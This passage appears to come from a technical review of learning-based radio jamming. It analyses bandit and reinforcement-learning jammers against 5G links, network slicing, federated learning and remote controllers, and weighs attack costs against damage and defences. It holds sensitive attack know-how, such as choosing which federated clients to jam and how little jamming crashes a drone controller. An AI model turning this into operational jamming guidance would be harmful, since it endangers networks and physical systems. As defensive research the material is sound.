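A later paper with the same main title, *Linear Jamming Bandits* (Schutz, Jakubisin and colleagues, 2024), applies the method to a 5G-type link with error correction. It holds the jammer's average power constant, so dividing by power no longer affects which attack ranks highest. It also makes the jammer's feedback unreliable. A device that misses the message announcing a transmission sends no report, and the jammer may misread the reports that devices do send.

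Error correction can also make exploration less informative. In tests without learning, Schutz and colleagues found that a jammer of fixed power destroyed nearly every block of data when the victim's signal was below a certain strength, and almost none when the signal was about 60% stronger. Near such a sharp boundary, many of a jammer's trials will fail completely, and it will learn little from them about which other attack might work.

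### A victim that keeps changing

The regret bound also holds for a victim that changes its settings at random, as long as the probabilities stay fixed and don't depend on the jammer, because each attack still has a stable average reward for the jammer to learn. The best fixed attack may do less damage than it would against a victim that never changed, but regret doesn't measure this reduction because it only compares the jammer with the best fixed attack against the same victim.

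When the victim changed rapidly in the simulations, the original algorithm couldn't keep up, because it gave old results as much weight as new ones. Amuru and colleagues therefore tested a version that regularly discards its old estimates. It followed the victim better, but its performance dipped at each reset while it explored again. The jammer has to keep exploring, and accept these dips, for as long as the victim keeps changing.

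Ordinary regret can be misleading if the victim reacts to the jammer. Suppose the victim strengthens its error protection after every strong attack. If the jammer has only attacked weakly so far, that protection is still poor. Ordinary regret assumes that every strong attack would have met the same poor protection, even though the victim would have strengthened it after the first one.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to correct this. Policy regret compares the jammer's results with those it would have had if it had made the same choice throughout and the victim had reacted to that choice. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent that may react to the entire history, though a guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent moves.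 *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

Amuru and colleagues leave the theory of such victims to future work. They report that their jammer easily tracked a victim that raised its power when errors increased, but raising power is a simple and predictable reaction.

The defender may also learn faster than the jammer. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026), a radar observes the jammer's action and uses a model to estimate how well each of its own options would have worked against that action. A bandit jammer learns directly only about the attack it tried.

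### The cost of listening

A jammer can also learn by listening before it attacks. This uses less power than exploratory jamming, but it delays the damage.

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) simulates a transmitter that delivers 0.766 packets per time slot without jamming. A jammer trained to predict successful transmissions reduces this to 0.050. A simpler jammer that attacks whenever it senses enough power on the channel reduces it to 0.140. The trained jammer therefore blocks 0.090 more packets per slot than the simpler one, or about 14% more damage.

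To get this improvement, the learning jammer spends 500 seconds collecting examples and 67 seconds training. At one slot per second, the simpler jammer would destroy about 355 packets in that time, and the learning jammer would need a little over an hour of attacking to catch up. Erpek and colleagues cut the preparation before training to 33 seconds by generating artificial examples from ten real ones. With equally accurate predictions, the learning jammer would then catch up in about 12 minutes, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. In the comparison, the simpler jammer also starts with its best sensing threshold, which it might otherwise need time to find.

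The victim can make this training less useful by deliberately making some wrong decisions, such as staying silent on a free channel. The table gives the victim's throughput, in packets per slot, against each jammer.

| Deliberate errors | Against the learning jammer | Against the simpler jammer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.140 |
| 10% of slots | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| 20% of slots | 0.216 | 0.120 |
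| 30% of slots | 0.194 | 0.100 |

At 20%, the learning jammer does less damage than the simpler one, so the attacker would have done better to skip the training. An attacker who can switch between the two would use the simpler jammer at that point, leaving the victim with 0.120 rather than 0.216. The victim's best level in the table against such an attacker is 10%, which gives 0.124. The defence is still worthwhile, but its benefit is less than half of its benefit against the learning jammer alone.

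A jammer has to keep spending time listening when its victim is learning too. *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong et al., 2020) studies a victim that uses RL to choose one of 16 channels, only two of which are good at any moment. Without jamming, the victim picks a good channel more than 85% of the time if it sometimes explores at random, and about 95% of the time if it doesn't. The jammer also uses RL. It can attack one channel per slot, and it trains for 200,000 slots before its first attack.

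The attack reduces the exploring victim's accuracy to about 14%. But under a sustained attack, the victim starts to develop a new policy that the jammer hasn't learned. The jammer therefore stops attacking and listens for 200 slots in each cycle of up to 2,000, which is at least a tenth of its time.

The jammer's reward depends on whether it picks the victim's channel and whether that channel is good, with no penalty for using power or listening. Wang and colleagues do test a limit on how often it can attack. At an attack rate of 30%, the victim's accuracy is 34.6%, about 50 percentage points below the 85% baseline. Without a limit, the jammer reduces accuracy by 71 points. Raising the attack rate from 30% to 100% therefore adds only about 21 points of damage, so even a modest penalty per attack could make the limited jammer the better choice.

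How much the jammer gains from training also depends on how the victim responds. If the victim adjusts how randomly it chooses channels according to its recent accuracy, its accuracy recovers to 39%. If it switches between two very different policies, accuracy rises to about 50%, because the jammer has to adapt after each switch. The most effective defence is for the victim to train its own imitation of the jammer and choose a channel unpredictably whenever the imitation picks the one the victim was about to use. Against this defence, a jammer trained for 200,000 slots lowers accuracy by only about 5 points, from the 95% baseline to about 90%. The defence assumes that the jammer is the same kind of learner as the imitation.

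### Learning in a simulator

The jammer can avoid most of the listening and failed attacks by training in a simulation. *PyJama* (Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues, 2024) presents software that simulates a radio link and calculates how small changes in an attack would affect the link's errors. The paper uses this software to train a jammer to divide a fixed amount of power among the parts of a transmission.

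In one test, a jammer that spread its power evenly destroyed about 7% of data blocks. A trained jammer destroyed up to 90% with the same power, so training moved it to a better cost–damage curve.

The power savings varied widely. In tests without error correction, a weak trained jammer matched an untrained one that used almost twice as much power, while a strong trained jammer outperformed an untrained one with 100 times its power. Across different power levels and numbers of users, training multiplied the bit error rate by between 1.00 (almost no benefit) and 7.19.

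Training took 5,000 steps, each with 64 simulated transmissions, or 320,000 in all. None of them used transmitting power or risked detection. The attacker does need computing power and enough knowledge of the victim's link to simulate it. That knowledge can go out of date, because the best distribution of power depended heavily on the number of users and the jammer's power. The simulator matched the victim's system in these tests, so they do not show how much of the advantage would remain if the model were inaccurate.

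### Jammers trained without a cost term

Some recent studies still train jammers on damage alone. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025) simulates a small device that gathers energy from radio signals and shares five channels with licensed users. The jammer observes the full state of the system, and its reward is the negative of the device's throughput, with nothing subtracted for power, sensing or training.

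Early in training, the jammer was on the device's channel for nearly all of the device's transmissions. After both had trained, this fell to about 2.5% of transmissions with the proposed defence. The device's inputs include an indicator of the jammer's activity, which may have made the jammer easier to avoid.

An attack with so few hits can still be worthwhile if each hit is valuable enough. If each slot of jamming costs c and each hit is worth b, a hit rate of 2.5% gives an average payoff of 0.025b − c per slot, so a hit must be worth at least 40 times the cost of a slot for the attack to break even. The study provides neither value. Counting hits may also underestimate the damage, because a device can lose throughput by moving to a worse channel to avoid the jammer. Abdolkhani and Hamouda report that the device achieved less throughput against the learning jammer than against one that chose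 channels at random, which shows that the learning jammer did more damage but not that it was more profitable.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each slot of jamming would not change what this jammer learns, because it must attack one of the five channels in every slot and the penalty would be the same for each. Showing that a defence deters the jammer would require both a penalty and the option of staying silent. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) includes a penalty for being detected in the jammer's reward, and a detected jammer must also spend time finding the victim's new channel.

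## Jamming a system while it is learning: network slicing and federated training

When jamming corrupts a system's training signal, some of the damage can come after the jammer has stopped paying for it. Suppose a jammer attacks for T time slots, does damage d in each, and leaves behind further damage R that appears after it stops. The damage per slot of jamming is then

d + R/T.

If damage is measured by its value to the attacker, this is also the break-even cost per slot. A short attack with a long after-effect could therefore be worthwhile at a cost that would make ordinary jamming unprofitable.

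*Security of Spectrum Learning in Cognitive Radios* (Bahrak and Park, 2013) gave an early version of this argument. A cognitive radio looks for channels that licensed users have left free, and keeps an estimate of how likely each channel is to be free. A jammed transmission lowers the estimate, so the radio may later avoid a good channel. Bahrak and Park warn that existing defences limit the immediate effect of jamming but not this long-term one.

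They do not measure the long-term effect, but their model suggests it is brief. With the channel statistics in their simulations, an error in the estimate shrinks by 30% per slot, so only about 3% of it remains after ten slots.

Bahrak and Park's attacker jams a fixed share of slots, called the attack probability, and chooses only which channel to jam. The attacker's cost depends on how quickly the victim would detect the attack, and is scaled so that constant jamming has a cost of 1. With the same channel statistics, the cost is about 0.016 for jamming 10% of slots and about 0.27 for jamming 50%, so five times the jamming has 17 times the cost. This favours light jamming over a long period. However, the model doesn't subtract the cost from the damage, so it has no break-even point.

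### Jamming network slicing

A base station that uses slicing assigns its capacity in resource blocks, which are small portions of its frequency band. Some slices, such as video, need a high data rate, while others, such as remote control, need a fast response.

*How to Attack and Defend 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) is another version of the slicing study mentioned at the start of the report. It simulates a base station with 11 blocks and three users. Each request has a priority from 1 to 5, a deadline and a duration. The base station uses Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Its reward is the total priority of the requests it serves, excluding any that the jammer hits.

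The limit on how many blocks the jammer can hit at once ranges from one to five. Shi and colleagues compare an RL jammer that learns from users' failure reports, a myopic jammer that picks the blocks where jamming does the most immediate damage, and a jammer that picks blocks at random. Each attack lasts 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds.

The table gives the largest drop in the base station's average reward, which is normally about 3.03 per slot. The last column shows the results with the most effective defence, described below.

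| Blocks jammed | RL jammer | Myopic jammer | Random jammer | RL jammer, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.78 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 1.77 | 2.25 | 2.20 |

The RL jammer trains to maximise the number of failed requests, but the results measure the base station's lost reward instead. Since the average priority is 3, a reward drop of 1.45 equals losing one average request about every two slots.

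The first block gives the jammer the best return. The RL jammer's damage per block is 1.45 when it can hit one block and 0.54 when it can hit five. With one block, the RL jammer does 46% more damage than the random jammer. With three blocks it does 7% more, and with four it does slightly less. The random jammer's figures are averages of 20 runs, while the others appear to come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the variation in the RL jammer's advantage.

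The myopic jammer does less damage than the random one when it can hit three or more blocks. Its choices are repetitive and predictable, so the base station learns to work around them. This learning also makes the base station vulnerable to false feedback.

### How long the slicing damage lasts

Shi and colleagues count recovery as complete when the average reward over the past 1,000 slots returns to normal. After RL jamming, recovery takes from 1,038 slots with one block to 2,086 slots (about half a second) with four.

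For the first 1,000 slots after the attack, however, that average still includes slots from the attack, so even a base station that recovered instantly would appear to take about 1,000 slots to recover. Measured recovery clearly takes longer than that only after the RL jammer's attacks on three or more blocks, when it takes at least 1,548 slots.

The same problem affects the reported total loss during recovery. Even if the base station recovered instantly, the total would be about 500 times the largest drop, or 1,357 for five blocks. The reported total is 1,410. If the loss was steady near the end of the attack, the difference of about 53 is a rough estimate of R. It equals the damage from about 20 slots of jamming. Spread over 10,000 slots of jamming, it adds about 0.005 to a d of 2.7, an increase of only 0.2%.

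Shi and colleagues do not test a much shorter attack, which might leave a similar after-effect while using much less energy. They suggest that a jammer could stop during the recovery to save energy or avoid detection, and then start again. On these figures, stopping would eliminate nearly all of the damage until the jamming resumed.

### What the slicing defences cost

One defence stops the base station from learning when its average reward falls by 10%. This removes most of the after-effect, but with four blocks jammed it increases the largest drop from 2.01 to 2.28, probably because the base station can no longer adapt to the jammer. The after-effect was already small, so reducing it does not justify the larger drop.

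Another defence has users send misleading failure reports, which requires some extra transmissions. The defence increases the damage in three of the five cases.

The most effective defence is for the base station to choose at random when several allocations look equally good. This does not lower performance when there is no jammer, if the base station's scores are accurate. Choosing at random from a wider set, including allocations that look only half as good as the best, can lower performance when there is no attack and gives no clear improvement.

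The random choice makes the base station harder to learn, so it doesn't protect against a jammer that doesn't learn. In the table, it brings the RL jammer's damage close to the random jammer's. An attacker facing this defence could therefore jam at random and do about as much damage without sensing or training. A 2024 slicing study uses decoy signals instead, which a later section covers. Because the jammer has a budget but jamming has no price, none of these results shows that a defence makes jamming unprofitable.

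### Jamming federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on many devices without gathering their data in one place. In each round, a server sends the current model to the devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the updated model back, and the server averages the models it receives. A jammer can block a client's download, its upload, or both.

In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulate ten clients training a shared model to tell two types of radio signal apart. Without jamming, the model is 94.4% accurate after 100 rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. The jammer listens for three rounds, chooses its targets, and attacks until training ends. Its budget is the average number of clients it can jam per round.

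| Transmissions blocked in each round | Accuracy | Points lost | Points lost per blocked transmission per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upload | 91.4% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two uploads | 87.3% | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| One download, always the same client | 63.1% | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Two downloads, always the same clients | 60.5% | 33.9 | 17.0 |
| One download on average, clients vary | 93.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One download and one upload | 64.1% | 30.3 | 15.2 |

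Blocking one download does about ten times as much damage as blocking one upload. A client that misses the download keeps training its outdated model and sends it back, and the server averages it with the others. Blocking a second download adds only 2.6 points of damage. Blocking an upload as well as a download takes the jammer twice the effort and does slightly less damage than blocking the download alone, so it is off the cost–damage curve.

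When the jammer blocks only the uploads of the client that makes the best download target, accuracy is 93.6%, because the other nine clients can train a good model without that client. A simple defence would therefore be for the server to ignore any client that had missed the latest model, which should reduce the accuracy loss from 31 points to about 1. The server would need confirmation that each download had arrived.

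The damage also depends on blocking the same client without a break. If the jammer uses the same budget on different clients in different rounds, accuracy falls by less than 1 point, because each client catches up as soon as one download gets through. The harm can outlast the jamming if training ends during the attack and people keep using the faulty model, but a simple accuracy test would reveal the problem.

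Jamming that sometimes fails has a similar weakness. Shi and Sagduyu also simulate jamming that succeeds between about 81% and 97% of the time, depending on the client. In the example they highlight, the jammer attacks the uploads and downloads of seven clients, making 14 attempts per round, and reduces accuracy to 76.7%. This is less damage than a jammer does by blocking one transmission per round with perfect reliability.

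Checking the targets more often doesn't help the jammer. When it chooses again in every round, blocking one download leaves accuracy at 94.1%. Once the attack begins, the jammer observes clients its jamming has already affected, so its observations become a poor guide to which client to attack.

### Training without a server

Some groups of devices train without a server by exchanging models with their neighbours. Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, test a jammer that can block about a quarter of the links.

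A rule for choosing which links to jam can work well in one network layout and badly in another. In a randomly laid out network of 20 devices, average accuracy is 94.9% without jamming. Jamming carefully chosen links reduces it to 89.7%, while jamming randomly chosen links leaves it at 94.8%. In a line of five devices, random choice does more damage, reducing average accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 78.3% for the careful method.

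Damage also depends on where the jammers are. When the researchers placed two limited-range jammers at random near the line, neither could reach any link, so the attacker would have paid for both without doing any damage.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) studies 100 vehicles that learn together to recognise malicious safety messages. The researchers vary the number of vehicles the jammer cuts off, which gives an approximate cost–damage curve.

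| Vehicles jammed | Average accuracy | Points lost per jammed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | – |
| 10 | 79.8% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 77.6% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 74.1% | 0.12 |
| 60 | 72.7% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 68.1% | 0.12 |

This curve starts almost flat, so a small attack does very little damage. Each vehicle keeps its own model and can still use what it learns from its own data if it loses contact, which limits the damage. No attack in these results, whatever its size, is profitable if jamming a vehicle costs the attacker more than about 0.12 points of accuracy are worth. This figure favours the attacker, because Demir and colleagues jam the vehicles that did best in an undisturbed run, which an attacker could not know in advance.

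### Waiting for everyone, or carrying on

In synchronous training, the server waits for every selected client before it updates the model. In asynchronous training, it updates the model whenever a client responds. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) recommends asynchronous methods as a defence against jamming, because the server can continue when updates are late or missing. The paper also reports that these methods generally do not reach the best possible model, so the defence can lower model quality even when nobody is jamming.

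*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) tests both approaches on a real 5G network with three clients. The jammer blocks the uploads of a chosen client. The test is run with a convolutional neural network, often used for images, and with a recurrent neural network, often used for sequences.

In synchronous training, jamming one client delays the whole group. With the convolutional network, an average round takes 44 seconds normally and 243 seconds under jamming, and training takes 152% longer. With the recurrent network, an average round goes from 26 to 195 seconds, and training takes 157% longer. Round times return to normal as soon as the jamming stops. Final accuracy changes little. For the convolutional network it is 89.4% with jamming and 89.2% without, and for the recurrent network it is 90.5% with jamming and 91.8% without.

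For the convolutional network, these averages imply that the jammer attacked about a third of the rounds, which took up about three quarters of the training time. If the jammer transmitted throughout those rounds, each second of jamming caused about 0.8 seconds of delay. The attack is efficient because all the clients have to wait for the jammed one. In a group of 100, the same jamming would delay all 100. A server could limit the delay by setting a deadline for each round, though it would lose the late client's update.

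In asynchronous training, the jamming causes errors instead of delay. Shuvo and colleagues measure the errors with test loss, which rises as the model's predictions get further from the right answers. For the recurrent network, they jammed about seven updates in a row. Test loss kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming ended, then began to fall.

Test loss in the jammed updates averaged 1.47 above normal, for a total of about 10. In the other updates, it averaged 0.83 above normal. These include the 15 in which the loss was still rising, so they add at least 12 to the total. In the formula at the start of this section, d is 1.47 and R/T is at least 1.8, so the after-effect more than doubles the damage per jammed update. In the slicing study, the after-effect added only about 0.2%.

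This result comes from a single jamming period, and the model eventually recovered. Its final accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming, so the damage matters mainly if people use the model while it is still training. The convolutional network recovered from a short burst of jamming within a few updates, but continuous jamming raised its test loss by 6.66.

Switching to asynchronous training therefore removes the delay but can give the jammer a lasting effect on the model. The usual ways of handling late updates may not prevent this. *FLINT* attributes the errors to incomplete updates and to stale ones, which clients computed from an old version of the model. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) points out that common asynchronous methods can give stale updates less weight, but they assume that every update arrives complete.

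### The cost of finding the right target

These federated learning studies measure damage without subtracting the attacker's costs. Identifying the right device may be one of the largest of those costs.

Shuvo and colleagues study this step. Their attacker listens to a client for 300 seconds and infers what type of model it is training from the timing and size of its transmissions. The attacker scores 0.93 out of 1 at identifying the type, as long as it is one of the three types the attacker knows.

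With a confidence threshold meant to accept about 90% of genuine training traffic, the attacker also accepted 88.9% of other traffic. If one device in ten were a training client, about nine in ten of the devices it accepted would not be clients. Jamming those devices would use energy and risk detection without affecting the training. In synchronous training, the attacker also gains little from knowing the type of model, since blocking any client that the server is waiting for would stall the round. The attacker needs to know which devices are clients, the task on which this test performs worst.

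Shi and Sagduyu's attacker needs different information, because it ranks clients by overhearing the models they send. This would not work on the 5G network in *FLINT*, where encryption hides what clients send. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that the attacker could instead judge the models from how clients behave.

In their results, blocking the best target's downloads reduces accuracy by 31.3 points, but the average reduction over all ten possible targets is only 8.7 points, and for two of the clients the attack slightly improves the model. Using the ranking to choose a target therefore adds about 23 points of damage compared with choosing at random. An attacker without the ranking would need to jam with far fewer resources for the expected damage to justify the attack.

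## Jamming learned controllers: the least jamming that causes a crash

A jammer can also attack a policy after training by blocking the signals it needs. If the policy is keeping a machine upright or in the air, a second without commands may crash it. The damage is all or nothing, and the attacker's effort depends on how much jamming a crash takes. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, train jammers in simulation to find how little is needed.

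### Controllers that choose when to send

In networked control, sensors send a machine's position, tilt and speed to a remote controller, which sends commands back to the motors. *An Overview on Denial-of-Service Attacks in Control Systems* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2019) describes two common ways to handle a missing command. The motors either switch to zero or keep applying the last command they received. Haroon and colleagues study the second, in which the motors keep applying a command after it has become wrong.

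A conventional controller sends commands at short, fixed intervals. The standard example is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which sets each command in proportion to how far the machine is from its target state. A self-triggered controller also chooses how long to wait before its next command, which saves bandwidth and energy. *Learning When to Act* (2026), by the same four researchers, trains such controllers with RL. Each decision combines a command with a wait of one to eight ticks, where a tick is 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. The reward is higher when the machine is steady and when the waits are long, and a weight sets the balance between the two.

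The trained controllers waited 0.28 to 0.40 seconds between commands on average, up to 3.5 times as long as a conventional self-triggered method. They sent commands more often when the machine was losing balance than when it was near balance. An LQR controller that spaced its commands evenly at the same average interval lost control of all three test machines, typically within 1 to 2.5 seconds. The trained controllers therefore depended on the timing of their few commands, which a jammer can disrupt.

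Both papers measure danger with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero when the machine is balanced and grows as it moves away from balance. For a pendulum held upright, V combines the angle with the speed of the fall, so a pendulum that leans slightly but is falling fast can have a higher V than one that leans further but is swinging back. Good control reduces V. The trained controllers also have a safety layer, which predicts the machine's next state and substitutes an LQR command if the prediction is unsafe, but jamming blocks that command too.

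### A price on jamming time

The jammer's choices mirror the controller's. At each decision, it lets the next command through or blocks the link for one to eight ticks. Its reward is

±1 + V/V_scale − w·(m/m_max)² + 100 if the machine crashes.

The first term is +1 if V has risen and −1 otherwise. V_scale is a constant for each machine, m is a moving average of recent jam lengths, m_max is eight ticks, and w is the weight on jamming. At constant power, energy is proportional to jamming time, so the attack that needs the least jamming time also needs the least energy. This measure does not account for sensing, training or detection.

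Training jammers at different weights can trace a cost–damage curve, since a larger penalty for jamming leads the attacker to jam less and do less damage. In *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating*, Kriouile, Assaad and colleagues (2024) solve a simple case exactly. A sensor reports to a monitor over an unreliable link, and damage is the average age of the monitor's information, in time slots. The jammer's reward in each slot is the age, minus a penalty if it jams. They prove that the best policy is to wait until the age reaches a threshold and then jam until a report gets through.

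The table applies their formulas to a link that delivers half of its reports when there is no jamming, and to a jammer that succeeds in half of its attempts.

| Price per jam | Age at which jamming starts | Slots jammed | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 67% | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 2.20 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22% | 1.78 |
| 3 | 4 | 12% | 1.47 |

Without jamming, the average age is 1. Jamming 40% of slots at random would raise it to 1.5, while the threshold policy raises it to 2.2 with the same energy. The threshold policy does better because it jams only to prolong damage that the link's own failures have started. This jammer will still jam sometimes under any finite penalty, because the age has no upper limit and the jammer can wait for a failure bad enough to be worth extending.

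The sweep by Haroon and colleagues uses seven weights from 0.01 to 10 and is harder to interpret. Their penalty depends on the square of a moving average, so the weight w is not a fixed penalty per second of jamming. Even at the highest weight, three full-length jams in a row, roughly what it takes to crash one of the machines, incur a total penalty of only about 4, compared with a bonus of 100 for the crash. The sweep can show which way of causing a crash the jammer prefers as the penalty weight rises, but the weights tested are far too low to find the one at which the penalty would equal the crash bonus.

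### A floor on the jamming needed

Haroon and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of jammed ticks before a crash. Suppose that one tick without a new command can multiply the machine's distance from balance, measured as the square root of V, by at most G1. V then grows by at most G1² per tick. If it starts at V0, it can be no higher than

V0 · G1^(2N)

after N jammed ticks. A crash requires V to reach a critical value, Vcrit. Setting the expression above equal to Vcrit and taking logarithms gives the minimum number of ticks,

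N* ≥ log(Vcrit/V0) / (2 log G1),

with the right-hand side rounded up to a whole tick. Unjammed gaps do not lower this floor, because the controller brings V down during them.

For the pendulum, log(Vcrit/V0) is 3.29, so V has to grow about 27-fold. G1 is 1.22, and twice its logarithm is about 0.398. Dividing 3.29 by 0.398 gives 8.3, so a crash takes at least 9 ticks, or 0.45 seconds. If the pendulum were built to fall more slowly, with a G1 of 1.10, the minimum would double to 18 ticks.

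To test the bound, the researchers jammed an LQR controller continuously from the start of each episode, and lengthened the jamming until at least 95% of episodes ended in a crash. The other machines were a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) simulated in two dimensions.

| Machine | G1 | log(Vcrit/V0) | Predicted minimum (ticks) | Measured for 95% crashes (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
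| Pendulum | 1.22 | 3.29 | 9 | 30 |
| Cart and pole | 1.23 | 1.02 | 3 | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 1.26 | 2.21 | 5 | more than 80 |

The measured figures are at least three times the predictions, for three reasons. The floor assumes that V grows as fast as possible in every tick, which rarely happens in a real machine. Vcrit is also the lowest value of V anywhere on the boundary of the safe region, and a machine can pass that value without crashing. Finally, the measured jamming time has to be long enough to cause a crash from nearly all starting positions, including those most favourable to the controller.

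Some episodes could fall below the predicted minimum. V0 is an average, so a machine that starts further from balance could crash sooner. The derivation also uses a simplified linear model and assumes that the motors hold the command suited to a balanced machine. A held command that pushes the wrong way could speed up the crash.

Even so, a defender who wants to know the least jamming that could crash a controller should start from the floor, because the measured figure applies only to one simple schedule. A defender who relied on the quadrotor's figure of more than 80 ticks would have greatly overestimated the jamming needed, since a trained jammer crashed the same controller with an average of 19.

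### When one unbroken block is best

Earlier theory suggests that a jammer with a limited number of jams should use them consecutively. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove this in *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System* for a linear system whose controller estimates the state from a sensor's reports. The attacker can jam n times in each active period and wants to maximise the long-run control cost, which penalises deviations and the effort of correcting them.

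Their result follows from how errors build up. Each missed report adds uncertainty and amplifies what was already there, while one successful report clears it. Suppose each miss adds 1 to the squared error and multiplies the existing squared error by 1.44. Three separate jams cause squared errors of 1 each, or 3 in total. Three consecutive jams cause squared errors of 1, 2.44 and 4.51, or about 8 in total. The block of consecutive jams can come at any point in the active period. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (2018) restates a lemma that if the attacker cares only about the error at the end of a fixed period, the best block is the one at the end of that period.

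Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the attacker has to rest between active periods, even the best jamming schedule leaves the expected squared error bounded, which is what they mean by a stable system. But a bounded error can still be large enough to crash a drone, and after a crash the attacker's need to rest no longer helps the defender.

Haroon and colleagues extend the consecutive-jamming result to self-triggered controllers, but in a weaker form. For a given number of jammed ticks, their upper limit on V is highest when the ticks form a single block. The actual V may be well below that limit, so an attack split into several blocks can still do more damage than a single block. The best attack they found against the quadrotor was split.

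### What the trained jammers achieved

For each machine, Haroon and colleagues trained jammers against four fixed controllers: an LQR controller that sends a command every tick, and three from *Learning When to Act* that put different weights on saving communication. They used seven jamming weights for each controller and three random seeds for each weight, which made 84 jammers per machine.

Two simpler jammers serve as baselines. The periodic jammer sends four-tick bursts on a fixed schedule and observes nothing. The greedy jammer uses a model of the machine and blocks the link for eight ticks whenever the model predicts that V will rise in the next tick. The table gives the average seconds of jamming per crash at the highest jamming weight. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to the controller's weight on saving communication.

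| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 1.400 | 1.076 | 1.136 |
| Pendulum, low | 1.548 | 1.044 | 1.064 |
| Pendulum, medium | 1.986 | 1.076 | 1.119 |
| Pendulum, high | 2.572 | 1.048 | 1.130 |
| Cart, LQR | no crashes | 0.889 | 0.876 |
| Cart, low | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.545 |
| Cart, medium | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.320 |
| Cart, high | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0.396 |
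| Quadrotor, LQR | 1.994 | 2.074 | 0.755 |
| Quadrotor, low | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 |
| Quadrotor, medium | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 |
| Quadrotor, high | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 |

The trained jammer had its largest advantage against the quadrotor's LQR controller, where it needed less than 40% of the jamming time of either alternative. It also caused a crash in every episode, compared with 58% of episodes for the greedy jammer. Better timing therefore let the attacker do more damage with less jamming.

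The averages count only episodes that ended in a crash, so they understate how much jamming an unreliable attack needs. If the greedy jammer's failed attempts used as much jamming as its successful ones, it would need about 3.6 seconds of jamming per crash against this controller, nearly five times as much as the trained jammer. The understatement is greater for the pendulum's LQR controller, which the periodic jammer crashed in only 3% of episodes. The jammer's average in those episodes was 1.400 seconds, but on the same assumption it would need about 47 seconds per crash.

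The trained jammer typically waited one tick before attacking the quadrotor's LQR controller, and split its jamming into 1.79 blocks on average. Haroon and colleagues attribute the jammer's advantage to the number of ways the quadrotor can fail. The quadrotor crashes if its tilt, horizontal position or vertical position goes too far, whereas each of the other machines has only one limit that matters. A break in the jamming also lets a new command through, which the motors hold when jamming resumes. The jammer may also benefit from choosing which command to freeze, and the bound does not account for this.

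On the pendulum, the trained jammer used 2% to 8% more jamming time than the greedy one, and both transmitted almost continuously until the pendulum fell. The trained jammer's only advantage was that it crashed the LQR controller more reliably; the greedy jammer failed to do so in 13% of episodes.

Against two of the quadrotor's trained controllers, the periodic jammer used about half as much jamming time as the trained jammer. It also needed no sensing or training, so an attacker who knew this would have chosen it. The researchers suggest that the fixed bursts happened to line up with these controllers' timing. They also blame the trained jammer's reward, which gives +1 for any rise in V, even near balance, where jamming achieves little. The results varied widely between seeds, so a better reward or more training runs might have produced an attack that needed less jamming.

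Precise sensing gave the jammer little advantage against the quadrotor controller with the highest communication weight. When retrained with noisy observations or with all speeds hidden, the jammer still caused a crash every time. It used 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.65 seconds under perfect observation. An attacker would therefore have little reason to pay for better sensors, at least against this controller.

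All of these attacks took place in simulation, and every jammer used a deep Q-network. The controllers stayed fixed while the jammers trained against them. A controller that retrained might remove the patterns that a jammer had learned to exploit, and Haroon and colleagues propose training the two together as the next step.

### Sending less can expose more

Theory gives a reason to expect that a controller that communicates less is easier to disrupt. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, study a linear system whose controller sends an update when its last measurement has become too inaccurate. They prove that the system stays stable if the long-run share of time under jamming is below

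(λ − s) / (λ + ρ).

Here λ is the rate at which continuous control would shrink a deviation, ρ reflects how fast deviations can grow during jamming, and s is an allowance for the error that the controller tolerates between updates. Tolerating more error saves communication but raises s. If λ is 1 and ρ is 4, the controller is guaranteed to withstand jamming for up to 20% of the time when s is close to zero, but only 10% when s is 0.5. The system might survive more jamming than the theorem guarantees.

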